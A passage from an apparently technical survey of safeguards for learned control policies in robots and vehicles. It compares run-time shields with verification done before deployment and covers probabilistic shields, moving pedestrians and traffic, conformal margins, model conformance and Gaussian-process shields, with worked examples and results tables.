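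- The average of the new levels, weighted by the probability of each next state, is no higher than the current level.
- No new level is lower than the least attainable risk in that state.

In the coin-toss example, the system starts with a level of 0.5. Before the toss, a policy that takes the dangerous action only on heads declares a level of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. These average 0.5, so the shield accepts them. A policy that takes the dangerous action on both sides would have to declare 1 for each, and the shield would reject this because the average exceeds 0.5. In general, a policy can pass the shield unchanged by declaring suitable levels if and only if it is safe.

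The same rule solves the three-stage example, where the initial level is 0.2. Failure always counts as a level of 1. If the policy takes the risky action at stage one, the level q for stage two has to satisfy

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × q ≤ 0.2

So q is at most about 0.11, below the 0.19 that another risky action would need. If the policy is careful at stage one, it can keep the level at 0.2 and take the risky action at stage two.

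The computed values of the least attainable risks must be exact or slightly too high. Value iteration, the usual method, starts too low and rises towards the true values, so stopping it early could make the shield accept too much risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a variant that also computes an upper bound. They prove that policies trained with the resulting shield are safe, and that the best of them approaches the best safe policy as the upper bound gets tighter.

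They tested the method on six tasks with limits between 0.1% and 5%, including a Pac-Man game whose safety model has more than 100,000 states. The agents stayed within the limit throughout training and earned clearly higher rewards than agents trained with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two common methods that build the safety constraint into the learning algorithm.

The method requires known probabilities, but *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends it to probabilities estimated from data. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) recompute a shield as their estimates change. *ProSh* (2025) replaces the model with a learned estimate of risk.

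Declaring risks also makes learning harder, because the policy has to learn how to divide its risk as well as how to act. Agents with the shield usually learned slightly more slowly than agents without one. The difference was much larger in two tasks where the direct route led through lava and the agent had to find a safer way around. Engineers can't simply add this shield to an existing policy, as they can with a classical shield, because an ordinary policy doesn't declare risk levels.

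## Why changing environments favour run-time checks, and where they do not

Pedestrians and other drivers move unpredictably, and Jin and colleagues think this hurts policy verification more than safeguarding. They write that in a dynamic environment, verifying a policy for all states can often efficiently provide only probabilistic guarantees, for example through scenario optimisation. A safeguard can still provide hard guarantees efficiently, so they chose one for their own method.

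Jin and colleagues' claim is about efficiency. Hard proofs about finished policies among moving agents are possible. For example, Prebet and colleagues proved that any policy that respects a certain condition never hits the car ahead on their simulated highway, however long the trip. Jin and colleagues make their claim only in passing while reviewing earlier work. Their experiments compare a shield with other shields and with retraining, but not with verification, so the argument for the claim has to come from elsewhere.

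### Counting the situations

A car approaching a stationary obstacle has two state variables, distance and speed. If engineers divide each into 20 intervals, they get a grid of 400 cells. Every pedestrian adds four variables, two for position and two for velocity. The table shows how fast the grid grows and how long a computer would need to check it at a million cells per second.

| Pedestrians | State variables | Grid cells | Time to check |
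|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 400 | less than a millisecond |
| 1 | 6 | 64 million | about a minute |
| 2 | 10 | 10 trillion | about four months |
| 3 | 14 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | about 52,000 years |

A run-time check starts from the car's current situation and looks only a few seconds ahead. Because the car's plan is fixed during the check, the safeguard can compare it with each pedestrian separately. If the plan lasts two seconds and the safeguard compares positions every 0.1 seconds, it makes 20 comparisons per pedestrian, so adding a fourth pedestrian raises the total from 60 to 80.

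Verification usually can't treat the pedestrians separately, because the network's action may depend on all of them at once. A policy might avoid either of two pedestrians when only one is present, but swerve away from one and into the other when both are. Engineers also have to fix the number of pedestrians before verifying the policy, and a proof for three pedestrians does not cover a scene with four.

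Bastani makes a similar argument about unfamiliar surroundings. To prove in advance that a policy is safe there, engineers have to include the layout in the state, and every wall or tree adds variables. They could instead repeat the whole verification in each new place, but Bastani considers this too much computation to do while the robot is running. Checking that a backup policy can rescue the robot from its current state takes much less computation, even though the safeguard has to repeat the check at every step.

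Bastani also tested a mildly changed environment. A network learned to move a cart while balancing a pole on it, in runs of 200 steps. It was perfectly safe at that length, but in runs of 1,000 steps its measured safety fell to essentially zero without the safeguard and stayed at 100% with it. This is evidence that a safeguard can handle situations outside the training data, but it has little relevance to traffic because nothing in the test moved except the cart and the pole.

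The numbers in the table also apply only to grids, and some problems have a much simpler structure. For a car following another car, only the gap and the two speeds matter, so the grid has 8,000 cells. Alavi and colleagues' proofs for monotone systems covered thousands of variables. The advantage that Jin and colleagues describe applies mainly to safeguards that plan or simulate from the current state, because a shield computed in advance has to cover its own grid.

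### Predicting everywhere another agent could be

For a hard guarantee, the safeguard has to allow for everything a pedestrian might do. Set-based prediction does this by computing a region that contains every position the pedestrian can reach by a given time. It needs only the pedestrian's current position and velocity, and limits on how people can move:

- With a top speed of v, the pedestrian is within a distance vt of the current position after t seconds.
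- With an acceleration of at most a, the pedestrian is within ½at² of the point that a constant velocity would lead to.

Both statements are true, so the safeguard can use the overlap of the two circles. Suppose the pedestrian can run at 3 m/s and accelerate at 2 m/s². After one second, the first circle has a radius of 3 metres and the second a radius of 1 metre. After three seconds both have a radius of 9 metres, and after that the second circle is larger. The limit on acceleration therefore helps most with short predictions.

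Hu (2026), in *Exposure-Window Online Occupancy Calibration and Learned Backups for Safe Navigation*, uses regions of this kind to protect a simulated quadrotor. The second region has a radius of

ε + ε′t + ½at²

where ε is the largest possible error in the measured position and ε′ the largest possible error in the measured velocity. Hu also stretches this region along the obstacle's direction of travel, so that it covers an obstacle that suddenly stops. The quadrotor's plan is acceptable if it never touches the predicted region of any obstacle.

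This kind of prediction doesn't require knowing what other agents intend, but the limits on their movement have to be correct. Krasowski points out that other road users are harder to model than the robot. Engineers often need one model that covers all cars, and may have only a few recorded trajectories to base it on, so they use simple models that overestimate what a car can do, such as a point that can accelerate in any direction.

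### Is it safe to stop?

The predicted region keeps growing, so after a minute the pedestrian in the example could be anywhere within 180 metres. But the induction proof behind a run-time safeguard relies on a terminal set that stays safe forever, such as standing still among stationary obstacles. Among moving agents, a car can stop in a place that is safe at first but becomes dangerous later, such as a level crossing before a train arrives.

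Jin and colleagues allow for this in their definitions by giving each time step its own set of safe states. Let Dₜ be the set of states in which the safeguard has at least one permitted action at time t. The requirement is then that

every permitted action in Dₜ leads to a state in Dₜ₊₁, whatever the environment does.

The induction works as before, but only if the later sets are correct. Engineers could compute them for the level crossing from a reliable timetable, but pedestrians don't follow one. If someone unexpectedly walks towards the place where a stored plan ends, that place may no longer belong to the terminal set, and the proof fails. Jin and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their shield, which checks future steps against the current constraints.

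One solution is to guarantee a weaker form of safety. Passive safety requires only that the robot is standing still if a collision happens. Every state in which the robot is at rest and clear of fixed obstacles then belongs to the terminal set, and other agents are responsible for not running into it. Legal safety requires that the vehicle obeys the traffic rules, so that it never causes a collision by breaking them. The proof may then assume that others obey the rules too. Krasowski expects autonomous vehicles without legal safety will probably not be certified for commercial use.

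Krasowski applied this idea to ships, using the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. The learned policy may choose only manoeuvres that comply with the rules, and an emergency controller takes over if another vessel breaks them. In about 500 recorded encounters, real vessels mostly followed the rules, so such emergencies should be uncommon.

Neither definition rules out crashes. A drunk driver can hit a car that is both passively and legally safe, and stopping in the fast lane of a motorway satisfies passive safety but is dangerous. Both definitions would also make policy verification easier, because a proof about a finished policy would not have to rule out the collisions they allow, so they do not give run-time checks an advantage.

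The other solution, which Hu requires for traffic that does not yield, is a refuge that the traffic cannot enter, such as a bay beside a corridor. The safeguard accepts an action only if the quadrotor can still reach the refuge afterwards. Without a refuge, the traffic could surround the quadrotor and no safeguard could protect it.

### When the safeguard stops everything

A hard guarantee is of little use if the safeguard never lets the system move. In a small example from Jin and colleagues, an obstacle that can move one cell per step, or stay where it is, may be in any of 5 cells after one step, 13 after two and 25 after three. Their larger test world has 49 cells, so a single obstacle in the middle could be in any of more than half of them after three steps. They have not added this kind of prediction to their shield, and they consider it especially difficult to find policies that are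 both safe and efficient when a lot is moving.

The same thing happens on a street. A person on the pavement 2 metres from the lane could run into it at 3 m/s in 0.67 seconds. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² can stop in that time only if it is travelling at 3.3 m/s (12 km/h) or less, even if it reacts instantly. A car with a hard guarantee of passive safety would therefore have to stay at or below that speed whenever it passed a pedestrian this close to the lane.

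Krasowski found a similar effect with data from real urban intersections. The policy reached its goal more often when the safeguard checked lane changes and lane following, but much less often when it also checked whether the car could pass safely through the intersection. The specification ignored the right of way, so the car had to allow for vehicles that were legally required to wait.

Hu measured the effect on NavRL, a learned policy that flies a quadrotor among moving obstacles. The worst-case safeguard allows for every obstacle to accelerate at up to 1 m/s² at any time. The adaptive safeguard adjusts this limit during flight but does not provide the hard guarantee.

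| Obstacles | Safeguard | Flights completed | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd that avoids a hovering quadrotor | None | 95.5% | 39 |
| Crowd that avoids a hovering quadrotor | Worst-case | 83.1% | 0 |
| Crowd that avoids a hovering quadrotor | Adaptive | 95.6% | 0 |
| Traffic that does not yield | None | 76.2% | 137 |
| Traffic that does not yield | Worst-case | 0% | 0 |
| Traffic that does not yield | Adaptive | 75.7% | 0 |

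In traffic that did not yield, the worst-case safeguard never completed a flight. The corridors were 2 to 3 metres wide, and the predicted regions filled them. A better backup policy raised the completion rate only to 0.7%. The safeguard was quick to compute and prevented every collision, but with so few flights completed, Jin and colleagues' claim holds here only if "efficiently" refers to computing time alone.

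Hu's adaptive safeguard keeps one limit q for obstacles slower than 0.5 m/s and another for faster ones. After new observations, it changes each limit to

q + η(m − α)

where m is the share of recent predictions that an obstacle broke by accelerating more than q, α is the share that the designer tolerates, and η controls the speed of adjustment. The limit rises after surprises and slowly falls when the obstacles move steadily. It can never exceed 1 m/s².

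Slow and fast obstacles need separate limits because slow ones are more likely to start or reverse abruptly. When Hu used a single limit in the crowd, the many fast obstacles lowered it, and the safeguard underestimated 59% of the movements of slow obstacles. In traffic that did not yield, the quadrotor also needed a learned backup policy that could steer sideways into a refuge. With a simpler backup that only braked, the quadrotor completed 38.5% of flights.

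Hu calls the absence of collisions a statistical outcome rather than an unconditional guarantee. When traffic did not yield, about 10% of predictions failed, against the designer's tolerance of 1%, partly because some obstacles accelerated beyond the maximum of 1 m/s². The quadrotor replans at almost every step, so most of these failures concerned parts of plans it never flew. In just 0.09% of cases, an obstacle broke a prediction for a part that the quadrotor did fly.

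The crowd was also a favourable test for the adaptive safeguard. In an open area with the same kind of yielding obstacles, it completed 57.5% of flights, compared with 62.7% for the worst-case safeguard and 88% for no safeguard. A simple shield that only reacts to nearby obstacles completed 97.2% of flights in traffic that did not yield, with ten collisions. Avoiding those ten collisions meant giving up more than a fifth of the flights.

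### Seeing every agent, and deciding in time

A safeguard that checks only the current situation needs accurate information about it. Bastani assumes accurate perception, including the position of every obstacle. If a parked van hides a child, a safeguard that accounts only for visible agents may allow an action that leads to a collision.

Engineers can design the safeguard to treat every area the sensors can't see as if it contained a moving obstacle. Hu does this at the edge of the quadrotor's sensor range. Suppose the range is 4 metres and obstacles move at up to 1.5 m/s. An unseen obstacle could come 1.8 metres closer during a plan that takes 1.2 seconds to reach safety. The plan must therefore stay within 2.2 metres of the quadrotor's current position, minus an allowance for measurement errors and the sizes of the quadrotor and the obstacle. The safeguard tracks at most five obstacles.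 If there are more, it treats everything beyond the farthest tracked one as unseen.

Faster vehicles need sensors with a much longer range. A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs four seconds and 40 metres to stop. An oncoming car at the same speed covers 80 metres in that time, so the range must be at least 120 metres.

The check also has to finish before the system needs its next action, whereas verification before use can run for days. The car in these examples chooses an action every 0.05 seconds. Jin and colleagues' shield took up to 1.8 seconds per step in a world of at most 49 cells, which would be far too slow for the car. A safeguard can treat a late answer as a rejection and follow its stored plan, so a slow check mainly makes the system more cautious. But the stored plan accounts only for agents that the safeguard knew about, or allowed for, when it made the plan.

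### Margins learned from data

Many recent systems replace worst-case regions with predictions of where other agents will go, and put a conformal margin around each predicted path. These margins are usually much smaller than worst-case regions, but the guarantee becomes probabilistic.

The guarantee also weakens as the path gets longer. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal margins and bounds the risk over a whole path in the usual way, by adding up the failure probabilities of all the checks. To be 90% sure about a path with 50 checks, a designer needs 99.8% confidence at each check, which takes at least 499 calibration cases. A single margin based on the largest error along each path avoids this requirement because it covers all the checks together.

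Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, are more pessimistic about hard guarantees than Jin and colleagues. They write that absolute guarantees often require accurate models and static environments. Their run-time method limits only how often and how badly the system violates its constraints in the long run. The method widens its margin whenever a prediction error exceeds that margin, and widens it further if the system also left its safe set. The designer chooses a tolerance α and a severity weight β. In the long run, the share of steps with a violation is at most α, and the average severity, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most α/β.

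The tests used four simulated systems without other agents. In one, MountainCar, an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley. With violations limited to 10% of steps (α = 0.1), the car violated its constraint in 1.5% of 10,000 steps, compared with 6% for a method that ignores severity. But the limit still allows about 1,000 violations in 10,000 steps, possibly all in a row. This may be acceptable for a building that gets slightly too warm, but not for a car among pedestrians.

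### When others react to the robot

Conformal prediction assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. A robot can violate this assumption by changing its behaviour. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car but might not if the car accelerated. Data collected with the slow car is then of little use for predicting how pedestrians react to a fast one. If engineers give the car a new safety margin, it drives differently, the pedestrians react differently, and the margin may be wrong again.

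*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) measured this effect in a simulation where car-like vehicles cross a circle while avoiding each other. Each vehicle uses a predictive planner, which keeps a conformal margin around a neural network's predictions of where the other vehicles will go. These planners are not learned policies with a safeguard, but the problem with the margins is the same.

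The usual method computes the margins once, from 1,000 runs in which the vehicles used no margins. Binny and Dixit instead collect 250 runs, compute new margins, let the vehicles drive with them, and repeat until the margins settle. This took four rounds. They also tested a version that retrains the prediction network every round. In the table, a "miss" is a position outside its margin.

| Vehicles | Margins | Collisions | Successful runs | Misses | Misses allowed |
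|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 43% | 57% | – | – |
| 2 | Computed once | 0% | 90.5% | 0.3% | 15% |
| 2 | Recomputed | 0.5% | 96.5% | 12.4% | 15% |
| 2 | Recomputed, network retrained | 1.5% | 97% | 4.1% | 15% |
| 3 | None | 35.2% | 24.5% | – | – |
| 3 | Computed once | 2.3% | 88.5% | 40.4% | 10% |
| 3 | Recomputed | 1% | 87.5% | 11% | 10% |
| 3 | Recomputed, network retrained | 0% | 97% | 7.1% | 10% |

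The margins that Binny and Dixit computed once were far too wide with two vehicles, and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. With three vehicles, the margins were far too narrow and missed four times as many positions as allowed. Engineers therefore can't assume that reactions will make an old margin too cautious. The methods with margins differed little in collisions, with a gap of at most three of the 200 test runs with two vehicles.

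Recomputing the margins helps only if they settle. Binny and Dixit prove that the margins settle if each change causes a smaller change in the next round. With three vehicles and no retraining, the margins did not reliably settle, and they started to change again when Binny and Dixit continued past the fourth round. The guarantee also applies only once the margins have settled, so the vehicles have none in the earlier rounds, while they collect data.

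Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want a guarantee in every round. Before the robot changes its behaviour, they widen the margin by the most that the change could affect the others:

new margin ≥ measured margin + β × change in the robot's actions

Here β limits how strongly the other agents can respond. The change in the robot's actions depends on the new margin, so the margin appears on both sides. To get around this, they also limit how strongly the margin affects the robot's actions, and combine the two limits into one number κ. If the measured margin q is smaller than the current margin r, the smallest new margin that is certainly wide enough is

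(q + κr) / (1 + κ)

They used this formula for a quadcopter with a learned policy and a barrier-function safeguard, flying among five others. They started with a margin of 8 metres and κ = 0.6. The first measured margin was 1.31 metres, so the updated margin was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 ≈ 3.82 metres. After five rounds, the margin was about 1 metre. The margins contained the other quadcopters' paths in more than 90% of runs, as required, and there were no collisions.

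But there were no collisions without the extra allowance either. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves and hardly changed their behaviour, so this test can't show that the allowance prevents crashes.

A simulation of a car and a pedestrian gave clearer results. The pedestrian moves away from the car, but the prediction was deliberately made without accounting for this. With the extra allowance, the margin settled at about 0.78 metres and met its 90% target throughout. When Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recomputed the margin without the allowance, it contained almost none of the pedestrian's paths in the early rounds. A margin of about 0.54 metres, computed only once, also failed almost every time.

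This method requires a value for β, which seems hard to obtain for real people. A slightly faster car might make a pedestrian wait instead of crossing, and no finite β covers such a sudden change. Engineers can estimate β from data, but then the guarantee is only as good as the estimate. The first margin also has to be wide enough, and the proof that the margins settle requires κ to be below one third. The quadcopters' margins settled even though their κ was 0.6.

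Worst-case regions don't have this problem, because a pedestrian can't exceed the physical limits whatever the car does. Statistical tests of a finished policy among people who react to it also avoid the problem, because the test runs already include those reactions. The resulting bound stays valid as long as neither the policy nor the people's behaviour changes. Engineers who use a safeguard with learned margins can get such a bound by fixing the margins and then testing the policy and safeguard together in fresh runs.

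## Guarantees when the model is wrong or has to be learned

A hard guarantee covers only behaviour that the model allows. In the earlier braking example, a safeguard that assumes at least 5 m/s² of braking lets a car travelling at 10 m/s coast for half a second when it is 16 metres from an obstacle. If the road is so slippery that the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², stopping takes 10²/(2 × 3) = 16.7 metres, so the car hits the obstacle even if it brakes at once. If it coasts for half a second first, it hits the obstacle at 5.8 m/s (21 km/h).

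Verifying the policy before use has the same problem. A policy that starts braking 11 metres from the obstacle is safe in the 5 m/s² model, because it stops within 10 metres. On the slippery road, it crashes in exactly the same way. Engineers could assume 3 m/s² instead, but the car would have to brake 6.7 metres earlier, even on dry roads.

Krasowski and colleagues therefore require a conformant model, which covers everything the real system can do that matters for safety. The model can otherwise be much simpler than the real system. They consider hard guarantees unavailable without such a model.

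### Widening a model until it covers the data

*Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* applies reachset conformance to physical machines. This requires the set of outputs the model can reach to contain the sensor measurements at every moment of every test case. If a model is conformant in every possible case, the real system can never produce an output outside the model's reachable set.

*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes a simple method of enlarging the disturbances in the model until its reachable sets contain all the measurements. Suppose a model predicts braking at 5 m/s², and recorded decelerations range from 3.8 to 5.4 m/s². A disturbance of up to 1.2 m/s² in either direction covers them all, but the safeguard then has to plan for braking at only 3.8 m/s².

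When several quantities are uncertain, many combinations of disturbances may cover the data. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) uses a linear program to find the combination that keeps the reachable sets smallest. The method also handles stricter kinds of conformance, which some safety rules require.

For example, suppose a drone must never fly over a school for two steps in a row. In the model, the drone is over the school at either the first or the second step, but never both. A real drone that is there at both steps breaks the rule, yet the model passes the test for reachset conformance because it can reach each of the drone's positions at that step. The model fails the test for trace conformance, which requires it to reproduce each recorded sequence as a whole.

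### The statistical claim beneath a hard proof

However many runs engineers record, the next one may contain something new. As Lützow and colleagues put it, exact conformance "cannot be certified from finite data". They use scenario optimisation to bound the probability that a new run fits the model. If the program chooses d sizes for the disturbances from n recorded runs, this probability is on average at least

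1 − d/(n + 1)

The pendulum example has five sizes, so with 500 runs the probability that a new run fits the model is at least 99% on average. A stronger guarantee from the same 500 runs is that, with more than 99.9999% confidence, this probability is at least 95%. Raising the 95% to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs.

If engineers prove that a policy is safe in this model, the proof applies to every real run that fits the model. With 500 runs, the chance of a violation is then at most 5%, and it may be much lower, since a run can leave the model without becoming unsafe. But each run in the pendulum experiments lasts only half a second. An hour contains 7,200 half-second runs, and adding up a 5% risk for each gives no useful limit for the hour.

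The bound also assumes that the recorded runs and the new one come from the same distribution of actions as well as weather. If test drivers always brake gently, the bound does not apply to a policy that brakes hard. This weakens a major advantage of safeguards, which is that their formal proof holds for any policy. The statistical claim about the safeguard's model may fail when engineers switch to a policy that behaves differently from the one in the recordings.

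In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), Lützow, Urbano and colleagues tested the approach on a real car brake. They recorded eight stops from 100 km/h under different conditions, including a wet disc and one that had corroded for several days. A model fitted to six of these recordings also covered the other two.

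This is encouraging, but the formal guarantee is very weak. The model has six uncertain quantities. If fitting sets one size for each, six recordings guarantee an average coverage of only 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. All eight tests used the same brake pressure, so they provide no guarantee for gentler or harder braking. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that a useful guarantee would need many more tests and more varied braking.

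If the system changes, for example because a supplier replaces a component, the old recordings may no longer apply. Engineers can enlarge the disturbance set by a margin based on experience and repeat the safety analysis immediately, but they have no statistical guarantee until they collect enough new data. They then have to decide how much to trust the old data, which Lützow and colleagues represent by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, the new disturbance set must contain the whole old one, and with λ = 0, the old data have no influence.

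Some disturbances have no maximum size. Engineers often describe sensor noise by a normal distribution, which gives even enormous errors some probability. If they assume that errors never exceed four standard deviations, about one reading in 16,000 will break this limit, or one every 13 minutes at 20 readings per second. A wider limit makes such readings rarer but never impossible, so a hard guarantee would require the system to stay safe under an error of any size. Krasowski and colleagues recommend probabilistic methods when no set can bound the errors or disturbances.

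### Checking the model while the system runs

After each step, a model monitor checks the previous state, the action and the new state, and raises an alarm if the model rules out that change. For example, suppose a model assumes that full braking decelerates a car by at least 5 m/s². If the car brakes fully from 10 m/s for half a second, its final speed should be at most 7.5 m/s, so a reading of 8.5 m/s would show that the model is wrong.

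The alarm may come too late. The car in the first example starts braking only 11 metres from the obstacle, and by the time it has slowed to 8.5 m/s a crash is unavoidable. The monitor could not have found the error sooner, because a coasting car provides no information about its brakes.

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, address this by starting with several candidate models, each with its own safety proof. At every step:

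1. Discard every model that contradicts the last observation.
2. Permit only actions that are safe under all the remaining models.
3. Let the learning algorithm choose among these actions.

Suppose the candidate models have braking of exactly 3, 4 and 5 m/s². At first, the car has to keep the distance that the 3 m/s² model requires. If it brakes fully from 10 m/s for half a second and slows to 8 m/s, only the 4 m/s² model remains. The car now needs 8 metres to stop, instead of the 10.7 metres required under the 3 m/s² model. The car learns this only by braking, so Fulton and Platzer also present a version that prefers safe actions that can rule out models.

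The system provably never becomes unsafe if one of the original models is accurate and the models still on the list always have at least one safe action in common. An accurate model never contradicts an observation, so it stays on the list, and every permitted action is safe under it. In practice, each model has to allow for measurement error, or a noisy reading could eliminate the accurate one.

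The theorem gives no protection if the real braking is 2.5 m/s² and every candidate model assumes more. It also doesn't protect a car that rules out the 3 m/s² model on a dry road and then reaches a wet one, unless the car puts that model back on the list. Fulton and Platzer do something similar in a simulation where a car crosses an intersection and then meets a pedestrian. After crossing the intersection, the car starts again with the full list.

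In their cruise-control test, an unknown factor changed the effect of the car's acceleration commands. The factor stayed constant during each episode but could differ between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, their method had no crashes, while an earlier method that used a single model had 204. Their method also earned more reward.

This method shows an advantage of run-time safeguards, which can use what the car observes to become less cautious during the trip. Engineers can also verify a finished policy under every candidate model, but a fixed proof has to cover all of those models for the whole trip.

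### Shields from sampled transitions

If the environment is random, engineers may know which states exist but not how likely each transition is. A probabilistic shield that treats probabilities estimated from samples as exact can miss risks that haven't appeared in those samples. For example, if a robot hasn't slipped in its first ten attempts, the estimated risk of slipping is zero, and the shield doesn't guard against it.

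*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces each estimated probability with a confidence interval. The resulting model is a robust MDP, which has a set of possible probabilities for each action in each state. The shield assumes the worst probabilities in the set. For example, if the chance of slipping is between 5% and 15%, the shield uses 15%. Otherwise it works like the shield for known probabilities that requires the policy to declare how it will divide its risk.

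The table shows how more data make such a shield less cautious. It gives the highest probability that the shield must use for a possible transition that has never occurred in the samples. The figures assume 1,000 possible transitions and 95% confidence that all the intervals are correct at once.

| Samples of the action in that state | Highest probability of the unseen transition |
|---|---|
| 10 | 65% |
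| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% |
| 20,000 | 0.05% |

Sampling alone cannot prove that a transition is impossible, so the method must assume that engineers know either which transitions can occur or a minimum probability for any transition that can. If this minimum is 1% and the observed transitions are certain to account for more than 99% of the total probability, no other transition is possible.

If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every policy that follows the shield keeps its risk below the chosen limit, during training and afterwards. This guarantee holds with the same confidence as the intervals. The shield also permits every policy that would be safe under all the probabilities the intervals allow, so its caution comes from the lack of data rather than from how it restricts actions.

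The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a gridworld with coloured bombs, and Pac-Man. Each shield used between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state, with an overall confidence of 95%. With few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Wherever a robust shield existed, the agents met the safety requirement. Their rewards rose with the number of samples and approached those of agents whose shield used the exact probabilities. Agents whose shields were built from simple estimates often earned high rewards early but frequently broke the limit at small or moderate sample sizes.

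Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, and the results are averages over three random seeds, so the tests could easily miss a risk slightly above the limit. The main evidence for the shield is therefore its proof. Collecting the samples outside a simulator would also require trying dangerous actions thousands of times. Sampling from a simulator avoids this, but the guarantee then covers the simulator, and engineers still have to show that the simulator matches the real system.

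### Shields with Gaussian processes

For continuous states, a shield can learn the equations of motion instead of a list of probabilities. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict a normal distribution instead of a single value. The distribution is wider where the model has little data.

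The shield works like Bastani's model predictive shielding, except that for each future step it predicts an ellipsoid that should contain the real state with high probability. It accepts an action if all the ellipsoids avoid unsafe states and the last one lies inside an invariant set. As training adds data, the ellipsoids shrink and the shield can accept more actions.

The guarantee limits the total risk by adding up the risks allowed at each step. It has several conditions:

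- Engineers already have a linear backup controller and an invariant set that it never leaves.
- The disturbances have known limits, and the system responds smoothly to changes in state and action.
- The model is well calibrated, so that its stated uncertainty covers its real errors with a stated confidence.
- Normal distributions describe the predicted states well enough.

The first condition is demanding for a method meant for unknown dynamics, because proving that a set is invariant normally requires a model. The Gaussian processes mainly help the system leave that set safely and return to it.

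Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on ten simulated tasks. By the end of training, its measured safety was 100% on all of them, while the proven lower bounds were between 90% and 99%. The table compares it on four tasks with model predictive shielding, which also had 100% safety, and with the constrained learning algorithm CPO.

| Task | Reward, Gaussian-process shield | Reward, model predictive shielding | Reward, CPO | Measured safety, CPO |
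|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a cart at a set speed while balancing a pole | 30.7 | 43.2 | 152.0 | 98.0% |
| Drive an underpowered car up a hill | 91.3 | 85.1 | −30.4 | 99.5% |
| Reach a target past an awkwardly placed obstacle | 22.9 | −1.8 | 15.3 | 93.9% |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 97.6% |

The comparison favours model predictive shielding, which had the exact equations of motion and was tested without disturbances or sensor noise. CPO had neither a model nor a backup controller.

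On the hopping robot, which has 11 state variables, the shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller chose every action. The robot collected the full reward for staying upright but did not learn to hop. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the backup controller and its small invariant set, and consider finding larger sets for such robots an open problem.

The shield also allowed some violations early in training, before its model was well calibrated. With too little data, a robust shield becomes very restrictive or can't be built at all, whereas a Gaussian process can make wrong predictions with low uncertainty. The theorem doesn't cover this last case because it assumes the model is well calibrated. An engineer who wants safety from the first step therefore has to calibrate the model beforehand with data from another source.

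### Learning the backup policy and the safe set

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) later removed the need for a ready-made backup controller by training one policy for the task and another to make a violation as unlikely as possible. The shield accepts an action if the second policy could keep the remaining risk low enough afterwards. The method also handles rules about sequences of events, such as requiring a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver.

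The method can use exact probabilities, estimate them, or learn the risk directly. With exact probabilities, the guarantee holds from the start of training. With estimated ones, it requires enough visits to every action in every state. Apart from a constant factor, the sufficient number is

(H/ε)² × S × ln(A × S/δ)

where H is the number of steps needed to detect danger, ε the allowed error in the risk, S the number of states, A the number of actions, and δ the chance that the estimates are too inaccurate. For 100 states, four actions, H = 10, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 90 billion visits per action and state. If the method learns the risk directly, the guarantee holds only once learning has converged.

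In small simulated tasks, the method nearly always reached the required level of safety, and most of the failures were in the larger of these tasks. Goodall and Belardinelli also tested a neural-network version on the submarine game Seaquest. This version earned more reward than the other methods and had a low rate of violations, but its guarantee depends on how accurate its learned model of the game is.

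*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* learns the safe set itself. From every state in such a set, some sequence of decisions keeps the system in the set for N steps with at least a chosen probability. The method assumes that the transition probabilities are a sum of known features with unknown weights. It also needs a small safe set to start from.

The system collects data inside the current set and uses it to propose a new one. It can't use the same data to certify the proposal, because the search may have picked a set that looks safe in that data only by chance. The shield therefore adopts the new set only if it passes a test on a second, independent batch of data.

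The experiments used a version of the hill-climbing car task, with 30 training runs each for deep Q-learning and SARSA, a related algorithm. All 30 runs of each algorithm stayed safe throughout with the shield, compared with only nine without it. With the shield, the number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 for deep Q-learning but fell from 23 to 20 for SARSA, probably because the shield blocked some of the fast movements needed to climb the hill. These results support the shield in practice more than its formal guarantee, since the experiments used a hand-tuned confidence margin instead of the theoretical one.

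## Using verification to decide where a safeguard is needed

Engineers can also combine the two approaches. Before use, they verify the policy region by region and record where they can prove it safe. At run time, the safeguard checks the policy's actions only in the remaining states.

This combination can be as safe as a safeguard that always runs. A safeguard accepts action a in state s if φ(s, a) = 1. If a verifier proves that

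φ(s, π(s)) = 1 for every state s in a region,

then the safeguard would accept everything the policy does there, so switching it off changes nothing. Proving a simpler rule, such as never accelerating close to an obstacle, is not enough, because a car that coasts for too long can obey it and still crash. A safeguard that normally relies on a stored plan also has no plan to follow if it has been off, so it must be able to find a safe action from scratch.

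The combination gives up one advantage of a safeguard, because engineers have to verify every region again whenever they retrain the policy.

### Switching the shield on and off

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) introduced this combination in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, because calling a shield at every step takes a lot of computation. Their method has four steps:

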